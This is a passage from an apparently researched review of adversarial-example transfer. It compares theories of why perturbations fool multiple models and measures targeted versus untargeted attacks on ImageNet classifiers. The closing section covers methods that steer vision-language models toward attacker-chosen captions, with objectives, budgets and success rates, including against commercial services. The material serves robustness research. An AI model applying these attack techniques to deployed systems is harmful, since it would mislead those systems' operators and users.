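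The evidence on transfer itself is a correlation. Ilyas and colleagues built the fixed-rule dataset with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The better an architecture did on clean images after this training, the more often perturbations from the ResNet-50 transferred to an ordinarily trained model of that architecture. The shared-feature account predicts this, because an architecture that readily learns the ResNet-50's fragile features should also be sensitive to them. But five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 in some other way might also score high on both measures.

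### Perturbations that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find perturbations without these properties. He trained a ResNet18 f on CIFAR-10, along with ten more ResNet18s, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. He then searched for perturbations that would fool f but none of the others:

minimize J(f(x + δ), t) + average over i of J(fᵢ(x + δ), y)

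The first term pushes f towards the target label t, and the second keeps the other ten models predicting the true label y. Nakkiran tested the resulting examples on a newly trained ResNet18 not used in the search, and counted an example as transferring only if this model also classified it as t. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, changing each label to the next class in the list.

| Attack | f gives t | New model gives t | Clean accuracy after relabelled training | Agreement with shifted labels |
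|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last column gives the share of clean test images that the relabelled model assigned to the next class in the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible content. The model trained with Nakkiran's perturbations learned little besides the visible content. The success set of f therefore contains many perturbations that fool hardly any other model, and ordinary PGD happens not to find them.

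The experiment shows that a perturbation can fool a model without adding features of the target class that other models recognise. It does not prove that these images are free of fragile features. The second term of the loss rewards any change that makes the other ten models more confident in the true label, so the search may well add fragile features of the original class. A model trained on those features paired with the next label would do badly on clean images for that reason alone.

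Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of learnability against transfer, and it fell on the trend line. New models learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's perturbations, which also failed to transfer, as the shared-feature account predicts. This is weaker support than it looks, since Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fail on other models. It is more informative that the perturbations also failed on new models and were useless for training.

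Engstrom and colleagues also report in their reply that models trained on the fixed-rule dataset generalize better from the fragile features than from the visible ones. Nakkiran's L2 results for ordinary PGD agree, with 33.2% for fragile features and 27.3% for visible ones, but his L∞ results show the opposite, with 23.7% and 40.4%. How much a new model learns from perturbations evidently depends on the attack and the budget.

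Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* instead interprets the relabelling experiment as distillation, in which the new model copies the old one by training on a large set of its answers. The original authors replied that the new model cannot be copying weights, because the effect crosses architectures, and that they had already proposed that it copies features. They also cited Nakkiran's dataset, whose labels agree with the old model's answers almost as often as those in the relabelling experiment. Training on that dataset does not reproduce the old model, so a large set of consistent answers is not enough.

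### Features in the data or in the model

Nakkiran also showed that overfitting alone can make a model easy to fool, using a task whose data contain no fragile features in any ordinary sense. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule on this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But a ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 images, wrong labels included, gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust after one pass through the data and lost its robustness as it memorized the wrong labels.

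Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a fragile feature is empty, because under it every dataset has fragile features. For any robust feature, one can write down a fragile function that agrees with it on all the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their framework admits features they did not intend, such as a robust signal combined with useless fragile noise, but argue that their experiments rule these out. If the fragile features were of this kind, a model trained on the relabelled images would link their robust part to the wrong label and fail on clean images. The account therefore depends more on the relabelling results than on the definition.

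Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the fragility to superposition in the model. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. An attacker can activate many unrelated features slightly, and the interference adds up to a large false signal in the one that matters. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 hidden units, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, and adversarial training reduced that number. Gorton and Lewis also used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into separate features, to count the active features in the last stage of a ResNet18. PGD raised the average count from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

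Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because perturbations activate interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right. If so, the experiment does not show whether the cause is fragile patterns in the data or overlapping features in the model. But for superposition to explain the result, different architectures would have to overlap their features in similar ways, because new architectures learned from a ResNet-50's perturbations. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, and they measured vulnerability, not transfer. Their results therefore support superposition as one cause of adversarial examples but do not establish its role in transfer.

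The training objective also affects which fragile features a model uses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared supervised classifiers with models trained by contrastive learning (matching different views of the same image), masked image modelling (filling in hidden parts) and diffusion (removing noise). Fragile features that helped within one kind of training were of little use to the others, and perturbations computed with one kind of objective transferred poorly to models trained with the others. This narrows the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because fragile features that were useful whatever a model is trained to do should have helped all four.

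### Gradient alignment and the victim's own weakness

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, approached the problem without reference to features. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input and ĝ the surrogate's. In the same linear approximation that served to count directions, a small perturbation δ raises the victim's loss by about δᵀg. With an L2 budget, an attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient uses δ = ε · ĝ/‖ĝ‖, which makes the increase

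ΔJ ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The budget ε is the attacker's choice. The size of the victim's gradient, ‖g‖, measures how vulnerable the victim is, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The cosine is the gradient alignment, and it equals the share of the best possible first-order increase that the attacker keeps by working on a surrogate.

This formula also shows why modest alignment can be enough. If the victim errs once its loss has risen by γ, the attack transfers when cos θ is at least γ/(ε‖g‖), the same fraction that limited the number of orthogonal directions in the method of Tramèr and colleagues. A cosine of 0.2 was enough in the earlier example. The models still need to have something in common, because the cosine between two random directions in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image is typically only about 0.04 in magnitude.

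Suppose an attacker uses the fast gradient sign method with an L∞ budget, and the surrogate's signs match a share p of the victim's gradient, weighting each pixel by the magnitude of the victim's gradient there. The attack then achieves 2p − 1 of the largest possible increase in the victim's loss. If p is 60%, it achieves a fifth of that increase.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, and on Android malware detectors. They used support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, and trained surrogates and victims on separate data. The cosine between the two models' gradients correlated with how close the transferred attack came to causing the same error rate as a direct attack on the victim, and with how similar the perturbations for the two models were. Surrogates trained on a fifth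 of the data worked about as well as the other surrogates.

For each learning algorithm, they also compared a simple model with a complex one, mostly by varying the strength of regularization, a training penalty that discourages complicated solutions. Simple models had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. They were also better surrogates, because their loss changed less when the training data changed, so an attack on them was less likely to end at a maximum peculiar to one model. This fits Dong and colleagues' earlier finding that plain iterative attacks overfit the surrogate. This kind of complexity can be compared only between models of the same type, which may be one reason studies disagree about whether simple or complex surrogates are better.

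The random forests show that transfer can depend heavily on the victim alone. One decision tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 was enough to change the classification. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross such thresholds whichever surrogate it comes from. Random forests were much harder to fool in the malware test, where the attack changed only a few features of each app.

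Alignment cannot explain every difference between surrogates. The cosine is the same in both directions, but *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet classifiers, found that transfer sometimes depends on the direction. Perturbations from VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but those from Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG-16. In the formula, the victims' gradient sizes could explain this asymmetry. But VGG-16 and VGG-19 were better surrogates than the other models across attacks, which suggests that the shape of the surrogate's loss also matters.

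*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that perturbations from adversarially trained classifiers fooled standard classifiers with other architectures more often than perturbations from standard surrogates did, in both targeted and untargeted attacks. This conflicts with the simplest version of the fragile-feature account, because adversarial training discourages a model from using fragile features and so should make it a poor source of perturbations that exploit them. The paper attributes the result to robust features being more universal than fragile ones. However, transfer fell again when the surrogate's training was too strict. A possible explanation for both findings is that slightly robust models drop the features most peculiar to one network and keep widely shared features that a perturbation within the budget can still change.

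The alignment formula gives the conditions under which a small perturbation transfers, but it doesn't explain why two models' gradients would point in similar directions. Shared features are one possible reason. In the two-value example, all models that learn weights near 4 and 40 have almost the same gradient direction, while the gradient of a classifier that uses only x₁ has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with theirs. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a real example, in which two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s learned similar weights and so had similar adversarial examples.

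### Perturbing the input or the representation

Two models can give the same output for an input but represent it differently inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* uses this fact to explain why some attacks transfer and others do not. Isha Gupta is the paper's lead author. Rylan Schaeffer, who had earlier reported failures of transfer between vision-language models, proposed the hypothesis. For example, suppose one model computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation and w is the weights of its last layer. A second model uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the models give identical outputs for every input.

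A perturbation of the pixels therefore has exactly the same effect on both models. But if the attacker adds a vector r directly to the representation, the output of the first model changes by w · r and that of the second by w · Qr. Suppose Q is a random rotation. The best r for the first model points along w, and its effect on the second model is its effect on the first multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, and in H dimensions its average size is about √(2/(πH)), or 0.035 for H = 512.

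The CIFAR-10 experiment used ten networks that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the pixels could transfer between them, but perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to. Neither a larger budget nor computing the perturbation on up to seven networks at once noticeably improved transfer. Similarly, attacks on the internal representations of language models transferred between fine-tuned versions of one model but not between independently developed models.

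These results count against the idea that transfer depends on models having the same internals. They are compatible with the fragile-feature account, which defines a feature as a function of the input, so the two models in the proof can use the same features. Their losses also have identical gradients with respect to the input, so the alignment is perfect. But the proof assumes that the models compute the same function, so it cannot explain why independently trained models come close to doing so. The features of the data remain the more plausible explanation for that.

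"Representation space" has a narrow meaning here. An attack that changes pixels to shift an image's embedding is still an input-space attack, because both models receive the changed pixels. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* nevertheless treats adversarial images given to vision-language models as similar to representation attacks, on the grounds that the models' adapters produce dissimilar internal vectors. The proof does not establish this claim, which depends on experiments with those models.

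### The same mistake or a different one

A targeted attack transfers only if the victim makes the same mistake as the surrogate, while an untargeted attack transfers if the victim makes any mistake. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) separated same mistakes from different ones on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, three sets of small images with ten classes each. They found that the same mistake was the most common outcome, which is hard to explain if perturbations only disrupt each model at random. Two models choosing independently and evenly among the nine wrong labels would agree only one time in nine. Same mistakes were also more frequent where untargeted transfer was higher. But a substantial share of the mistakes differed, even between similar models and at every perturbation size.

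Waseda and colleagues present evidence that models can share fragile features and still make different mistakes, because they use those features differently. Suppose a perturbation adds to a picture of a dog a faint texture that occurs in photographs of both cats and frogs. The surrogate may treat the texture mainly as evidence for "cat", while the victim recognises cats by other features and treats the texture as evidence for "frog". Both models respond to the texture, but the surrogate's answer changes from "dog" to "cat" and the victim's changes from "dog" to "frog".

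Gradient alignment has the same limitation when an attacker measures it with the loss on the true label. When the true label is "dog", that loss rises whenever the score for "dog" falls relative to the others, so two models can have closely aligned gradients because the same changes to an image lower the relative "dog" score in both. An attack that targets "cat" also needs the gradients of the loss on "cat" to align, which alignment on the "dog" loss does not guarantee.

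Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD indicate how often a chosen label transfers under favourable conditions. The surrogate and the victim had the same architecture and training data, and the perturbation produced the target label on the surrogate almost every time. The victim gave that label for 82.5% of the images with the L2 budget and 52.1% with the L∞ budget. The remaining images include some that the victim still classified correctly and others that it misclassified with a different label, which an untargeted attacker could have counted as successes.

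## What it costs to demand a chosen label

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label usually needs a modestly larger perturbation, even on a model whose weights the attacker can read, and the perturbation transfers to other models less often. Early targeted attacks almost never transferred between ImageNet classifiers. Later ones have closed much of the gap with untargeted attacks, though mostly against undefended models.

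### Extra distortion on a single model

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, measured how much larger the perturbation must be to produce a chosen label on networks attacked directly. Their attack stopped as soon as the model gave a wrong label or, in the targeted case, the chosen one, so the result approximates the smallest perturbation that works. They measured distortion as mean squared error, which is the squared L2 length of δ divided by the number of input values n, where each input value is between 0 and 1. For each model, they report the distortion that is enough for 90% of the images.

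To vary n without changing the content, they shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so n ranges from 12,288 to 480,000. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten image generators, and the classifier is trained to identify which generator made each picture. For every dataset and size, they trained 16 models (four architectures, each with no defence or one of three defences) and compared targeted and untargeted attacks on the most robust one.

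The table gives the targeted distortion divided by the untargeted distortion, both for the average target class and for the hardest one.

| Dataset | Target class | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
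| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

These are ratios of squared lengths, so a perturbation aimed at an average target was about 1.5 to 2 times as long as an untargeted one, and one aimed at the hardest target was up to 2.5 times as long.

The ratio mostly falls as image size increases, but on ResynthDB it ends higher than it began. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuation, because the perturbations there are tiny. A change of model may also contribute. The most robust ResynthDB model was a MobileNet at the two smallest sizes, an EfficientNet at 256 pixels and a CLIP-based classifier at 400, so the ratios don't all come from the same network. The most robust Food-30 model was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at every size, so the steady fall in the Food-30 average is the best evidence for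 the trend.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also report that the absolute difference between the two distortions shrinks. This is weaker evidence, because untargeted distortion on Food-30 fell by a factor of more than five, so the difference would have shrunk even if the ratio had stayed constant. For the hardest ResynthDB target, the difference rose slightly between 256 and 400 pixels. The ratios are also somewhat uncertain, because the team tuned the step size for the untargeted attacks but kept it fixed for the targeted ones. Better tuning might lower the targeted distortion.

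### A theorem about very large inputs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the extra distortion becomes negligible as n grows. Their proof treats inputs as points in an n-dimensional cube. In high dimensions, nearly all of the cube lies close to any region that fills at least half of it. An untargeted attack benefits directly, because the inputs that receive a label other than the true one normally fill more than half the cube.

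The region for a single chosen label is smaller. Let V₀ be the smallest share of the cube that any label's region fills. Widening such a region by a distance

ε₀ = √( ln(1/V₀) / π )

is enough to make it fill half the cube, and from there the untargeted argument applies. This extra distance does not depend on n. An untargeted perturbation with a mean squared error of γ has length √(nγ), which does grow with n, so the bound on targeted distortion exceeds the untargeted one by a factor of about

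(1 + ε₀/√(nγ))²

For 15 labels with regions of equal size, ε₀ is 0.93. If γ is 0.0001, the factor is 3.4 for a 64-pixel image and 1.3 for a 400-pixel one.

The theorem requires V₀ to stay above some fixed value as n grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this reasonable for an accurate classifier with a fixed number of classes. But most points in the cube look like static, and accuracy on photographs does not limit how a classifier divides static among its labels.

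The theorem also requires the images of each class to be spread out, with a probability density of at most U. The chance that no targeted perturbation of the stated size exists is then at most U·e^(−πnγ). The paper's own measurements count against this assumption. The team enclosed each class in a box whose volume shrank like e^(−λn), and for VegSeed the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96. Fitting a class into so small a volume requires U to be at least e^(λn), so the bound on the chance of failure is below 1 only if πγ exceeds λ. In these experiments γ is below 0.001, which makes πγ hundreds of times too small, so the theorem guarantees nothing about such images.

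The measured lengths do not match the proof either. In L2 length, the targeted perturbation on Food-30 was longer than the untargeted one by about 1.7 at 64 pixels and 3.2 at 400, whereas the proof gives a constant gap of 1.04 for 30 equal regions. The ratio of targeted to untargeted length still fell, because the untargeted length grew proportionally more than the gap, from about 2.0 to 5.2. The shrinking relative gap is therefore an experimental finding, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether it comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

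### Transfer between ImageNet classifiers

A targeted perturbation that is only slightly harder to find on one model than an untargeted one may still fail to produce its label on another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, first tested this on ImageNet. They took 100 photographs that five classifiers all labelled correctly and hand-picked a target label for each that was very different in meaning from the correct one. They ran 100 optimization steps, using either one classifier or four at once as surrogates, and tested the results on a classifier they had left out. For attacks with one surrogate, the table gives the range over the four possible surrogates.

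| Victim | One surrogate, any wrong label | One surrogate, chosen label | Four surrogates, any wrong label | Four surrogates, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 1–4% | 100% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 1–2% | 99% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 0–3% | 98% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 1–2% | 94% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 1% | 95% | 11% |

With one surrogate, the attack always produced the chosen label on the surrogate but almost never on the victim. Larger perturbations did not help. The best success rate was 10%, even when Liu and colleagues counted any attack that put the chosen label among the victim's top five.

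Attacking four surrogates together made a large difference. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the four models assign to the target, so the search tends to find changes that move several models towards the same label. The average can be high even if one model assigns the target a low probability, and success on the individual surrogates ranged from 63% to 99%.

The perturbations in this experiment were large by later standards. The root-mean-square change per colour value, on the 0–255 scale, was about 23 with one surrogate. With four, it was about 17 for untargeted attacks and 30 for targeted ones. The now common L∞ budget of 16/255 limits it to 16. Since the targeted attacks with four surrogates used much more distortion than the untargeted ones, the gap at equal distortion would probably have been wider than the table suggests.

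To look for the reason, Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that five classifiers gave around one photograph of an anemone fish, in a plane spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. The boundary around the correct label was in nearly the same place for all five models, which fits the easy transfer of untargeted attacks. Just beyond the boundary, the three ResNets gave the same wrong label, "orange". Further out, the models disagreed about the label. No model gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the plane, so an attacker confined to it could not have reached the vast majority of targets. This helps explain why one-step targeted attacks usually failed even on the surrogate.

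A second plane contained the direction found by a targeted attack on four surrogates. In this plane, the regions where the four models gave the target label lined up closely. ResNet-101, which was not used in the attack, also had a region with that label, centred in almost the same place but much smaller. The direction therefore partly transferred to ResNet-101, but with less room for error.

The number of possible outputs may also affect how often a targeted attack transfers. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, hypothesizes that attacks with more specific targets transfer less often. There are about 10²⁶ possible five-word English transcripts, but only ten labels in CIFAR-10. Nakkiran's targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 transferred far more often than the single-surrogate attacks of Liu and colleagues on ImageNet, which fits the hypothesis. But his surrogate and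 victim models shared an architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of labels.

Transfer also depends heavily on the individual input. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated an expected transfer rate for each starting point and found none above 0.6 for targeted attacks. Even for untargeted attacks, very few reached 0.8.

### Longer searches and the logit loss

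Part of the difficulty came from how researchers ran the attacks. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that researchers usually stopped targeted attacks after a few steps, before the attacks reached their best transfer rates. Given enough steps, simple attacks achieved what they call surprisingly strong targeted transfer, without additional data or a new model trained for each target class. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) concludes from their work that the field had overestimated the difficulty.

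Zhao and colleagues also replaced cross-entropy with a simpler loss. A classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. If pₜ is the probability of the target t, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is pₜ − 1. *S4ST* (2024) explains that this gradient vanishes as the surrogate becomes confident in the target.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 labels and the target's logit exceeds all the others by the same margin m. Then

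pₜ = eᵐ / (eᵐ + 999)

| Margin m | Probability of the target | Cross-entropy gradient | Logit-loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.9% | −0.87 | −1 |
| 10 | 95.7% | −0.043 | −1 |
| 15 | 99.97% | −0.0003 | −1 |

Raising the margin from 10 to 15 shrinks the cross-entropy gradient by a factor of about 140. The logit loss is the negative of the target's logit, so its gradient stays at −1 and the search keeps raising that logit however confident the surrogate already is. This helps transfer in the same way that overshooting the surrogate's boundary did in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments.

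A small gradient does not by itself stop the search, because the sign step in PGD ignores the gradient's size. Size does matter when an attack sums gradients from several altered copies of an image, because copies that the surrogate already confidently assigns to the target contribute almost nothing. Rounding can also interfere, because at a margin of about 24, single-precision arithmetic rounds pₜ to exactly 1 and the target's own term drops out of the gradient.

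*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits during attacks on a ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the logits of the target and its closest rivals rose together in the first few steps, and the target's margin over them soon levelled off. The paper therefore rescales the logits so that the margin keeps growing. In a later benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that rescaling had hardly any benefit over the plain logit loss. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, VGG-16 gave the chosen label for 21.9% of images with rescaling and 22.8% with the plain logit loss. Both attacks produced the target on the surrogate itself less than 60% of the time, while most other attacks came close to 100%, so the benchmark's settings may not have suited these two.

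Cross-entropy can still work between some pairs of models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) used it to attack a ResNet-50 surrogate with random targets, and the chosen label transferred to DenseNet-121 for 44.9% of images, to VGG-16 for 30.5% and to Inception v3 for 3.9%. The paper then fine-tuned the finished perturbations on the surrogate's internal features instead of its output, averaging along the way, which raised the rates to 66.3%, 60.2% and 13.6%. The choice of victim affected the rates more than the fine-tuning did.

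### Generators and randomized surrogates

Another way to get a label across is to imitate how a model responds to real pictures of the target class. In 2021, Naseer and colleagues introduced Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP), which trains a generator to do this. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the generator learns to make a classifier's outputs for perturbed images match its outputs for images of the target. One measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

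KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

where P and Q are two sets of probabilities over the labels. The divergence is zero only if every probability matches. A photograph of a tabby cat, for example, usually also gives some probability to other kinds of cat, and the generator has to reproduce that pattern as well as the top label. TTP also compares how similar neighbouring images are to one another, and it trains on altered copies of the images as well as the originals.

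In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, TTP produced the chosen label for 71.8% of images on VGG-16 but only 8.0% on ViT, a vision transformer. A later generator, M3D, trains against two classifiers at once and is meant to reduce the disagreement between them. It reached 89.2% on VGG-16 and 32.5% on ViT.

In *RaPA*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) traced some failures of transfer to perturbations that rely on a small number of the surrogate's parameters. They computed targeted perturbations on a ResNet-50, removed the 0.5% of its parameters most important to each perturbation, and tested the same images on the pruned network. The success rate of one standard attack fell from 98.2% to 16.0%, while removing the least important 0.5% had almost no effect. A perturbation that depends on so few parameters is unlikely to work on a network with different ones.

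Their remedy, random parameter pruning, sets a small random selection of the surrogate's parameters to zero every time the attack computes a gradient. For ResNet-50 the share is 5%, drawn from the linear and normalization layers. A perturbation then has to work on many slightly different networks, as in the attack on four surrogates by Liu and colleagues, but the attacker needs only one trained model. Su and colleagues show that if p is the probability of removing a parameter, the expected loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus

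(p(1 − p)/2) · Σᵢ θᵢ² · ∂²J/∂θᵢ²

Here θᵢ is a parameter and J is the attack's loss. The added term penalizes perturbations that would be less successful if particular parameters were removed. In the same removal test, perturbations from this attack still succeeded 64.5% of the time.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack tested by Su and colleagues had an average targeted success rate of 45.0% on five vision transformers and a CLIP model, compared with 33.3% for the next best attack. Its rates ranged from 15.6% on CLIP to 75.4% on LeViT. Combining it with a retrained surrogate raised the average to 58.3%. The perturbations, made under the 16/255 budget, are smaller than those of Liu and colleagues but take far more computation to produce. Su and colleagues ran every attack for 1,000 steps, with five gradient computations per step.

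In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a different attack, L2T, performs best. It learns at each step which combination of image transformations to apply before computing the gradient. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, it produced the chosen label for 80.5% of images on VGG-16, 41.5% on ViT and 84.3% on Swin, another transformer. Its average, including the surrogate itself, was 56.6%, against 41.3% for Everywhere, although Wang and colleagues rank Everywhere first among attacks of this kind in their commentary.

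Defended models remain much harder to attack. L2T produced the chosen label for only 0.2% of images on an adversarially trained model and 2.9% on a model that cleans its input with a diffusion model. OPS, which combines random transformations with random perturbations, reached 45.2% and 39.1% on the same two models, but only 19.7% on VGG-16. Su and colleagues report 88.2% for random pruning against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so results on one adversarially trained model are apparently a poor guide to results on another.

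### Comparing targeted and untargeted attacks fairly

Wang and colleagues rated several attacks on both goals, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows success rates from a ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Attack | VGG-16, any wrong label | VGG-16, chosen label | ViT, any wrong label | ViT, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |
| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
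| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| STM | 90.2% | 14.9% | 56.7% | 3.4% |

The untargeted rates on VGG-16 are all high and fairly close together, but they don't predict the targeted rates well. The four attacks that cause the most errors on VGG-16 rank in exactly the opposite order when measured by how often the victim outputs the chosen label.

It is tempting to read the higher untargeted rates as a sign that dropping the target produces better perturbations. But a victim that gives the chosen wrong label has also given a wrong label. On any one set of perturbations, therefore,

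untargeted success rate ≥ targeted success rate

This holds for every victim and every attack, so a higher untargeted rate alone does not show that the perturbations are better or more varied. Suppose an untargeted attack fools a victim on 90% of images, and a targeted attack produces its chosen label on 40%. If the targeted perturbations cause other errors on a further 52%, they fool the victim on 92% of images, which makes them the better choice even for an attacker who only wants the model to be wrong.

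Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model, training data or labels. They judged by eye whether each targeted image received labels close to the target, and whether it received labels unrelated to its true content. For images computed on VGG-16 alone, the rates were 2% and 57%, so counting only target matches would have made the perturbations look almost useless. For images computed on four surrogates, the rates were 18% and 76%.

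The targeted transfer rate can exceed the untargeted rate if the two have different denominators. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) calculates its untargeted rate over all examples that fool the surrogate, and its targeted rate over only those that the surrogate assigns the target label. For example, 100 perturbed images might all fool the surrogate, 50 of them with the target label. If the victim also assigns the target label to those 50 but classifies the other 50 correctly, the targeted rate is 100% and the untargeted rate is 50%. Both are legitimate measures of transfer, but they measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is better.

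Errors that the model makes without any attack can also inflate the untargeted rate. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, even weak untargeted attacks succeed about 40% of the time on the adversarially trained model, and stronger ones often add only a few percentage points. Most of the weak attacks' successes are probably on images that the model gets wrong anyway. These errors add almost nothing to the targeted rate, because the model rarely gives a particular wrong label by accident. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by using only photographs that every model classified correctly.

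A fair test of targeted and untargeted attacks would use the same images, surrogates, victims, perturbation budget and total number of gradient computations for both. The benchmark runs untargeted attacks for 10 steps and targeted ones for 300, so their gradient computations are not equal. Researchers would also tune both attacks equally. They would save the perturbed images as ordinary image files, as Wang and colleagues recommend, because rounding the pixel values can weaken a perturbation. They would count any wrong label as a success for both attacks, and separately record how often each victim gives the chosen label for targeted perturbations or the surrogate's wrong label for untargeted ones.

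The choice of target also needs care, because an untargeted attack can end at whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, while a targeted attack may have to reach a random or deliberately distant one. To separate the effect of the search from the difficulty of the label, researchers could divide the targeted attack's computing time among several labels per image and count any resulting error as a success, as Gowal and colleagues did in the white-box setting.

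The untargeted success rate doesn't measure how varied the errors are. An attack that made every victim model output "orange" would have an untargeted success rate of nearly 100% while producing only one kind of error. To find out whether dropping the target widens the set of perturbations explored, researchers would have to collect equal numbers of successful perturbations from targeted and untargeted attacks, then compare the labels they produce and the directions they span.

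## Steering a vision-language model towards a target text

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so an attacker can name the target exactly. Because a vision-language model can answer with any sentence, the attacker has to express the target in a form that a surrogate can score, and researchers have to decide how close the victim's answer must come to it. Early targeted attacks on vision-language models transferred poorly to most models, like the first targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. By 2026, targeted attacks on vision-language models usually succeeded even on commercial ones, although researchers count any answer with roughly the right meaning as a success.

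### Matching the sentence or a picture of it

In 2023, Zhao, Pang and colleagues introduced AttackVLM in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, and later attacks of this kind followed its setup. They are a different group from Zhao, Liu and Larson, who studied longer searches. For each ImageNet photograph, they picked a random caption from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and tried to make the victim describe the photograph as if it matched the caption. The attacker could not inspect the victim or change the question, and the L∞ budget was 8/255.

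Let E be the surrogate's image encoder, T its text encoder and s the target sentence. The first objective moves the embedding of the image towards that of the sentence:

maximize E(x + δ) · T(s) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For the second objective, the attacker turns the sentence into a picture with a text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, and replaces T(s) with the picture's embedding. The attacker only needs the finished picture, so the generator can be a commercial service. Both searches use 100 steps of PGD.

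On the surrogate models, matching the target text looked far better than matching a picture generated from it. With one version of CLIP, an unrelated photograph had a similarity of 0.142 to the target sentence, and the generated picture had a similarity of 0.313. Perturbing the photograph to match the picture raised its similarity to the sentence to 0.302, while perturbing it to match the text raised it to 0.570.

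The order was reversed on the victim models. Zhao and colleagues asked each victim model what the image contained, then used five CLIP text encoders to measure the similarity between its answer and the target sentence. The table gives the average over the five encoders.

| Victim | Clean image | Text target | Picture target | Picture target, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
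| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
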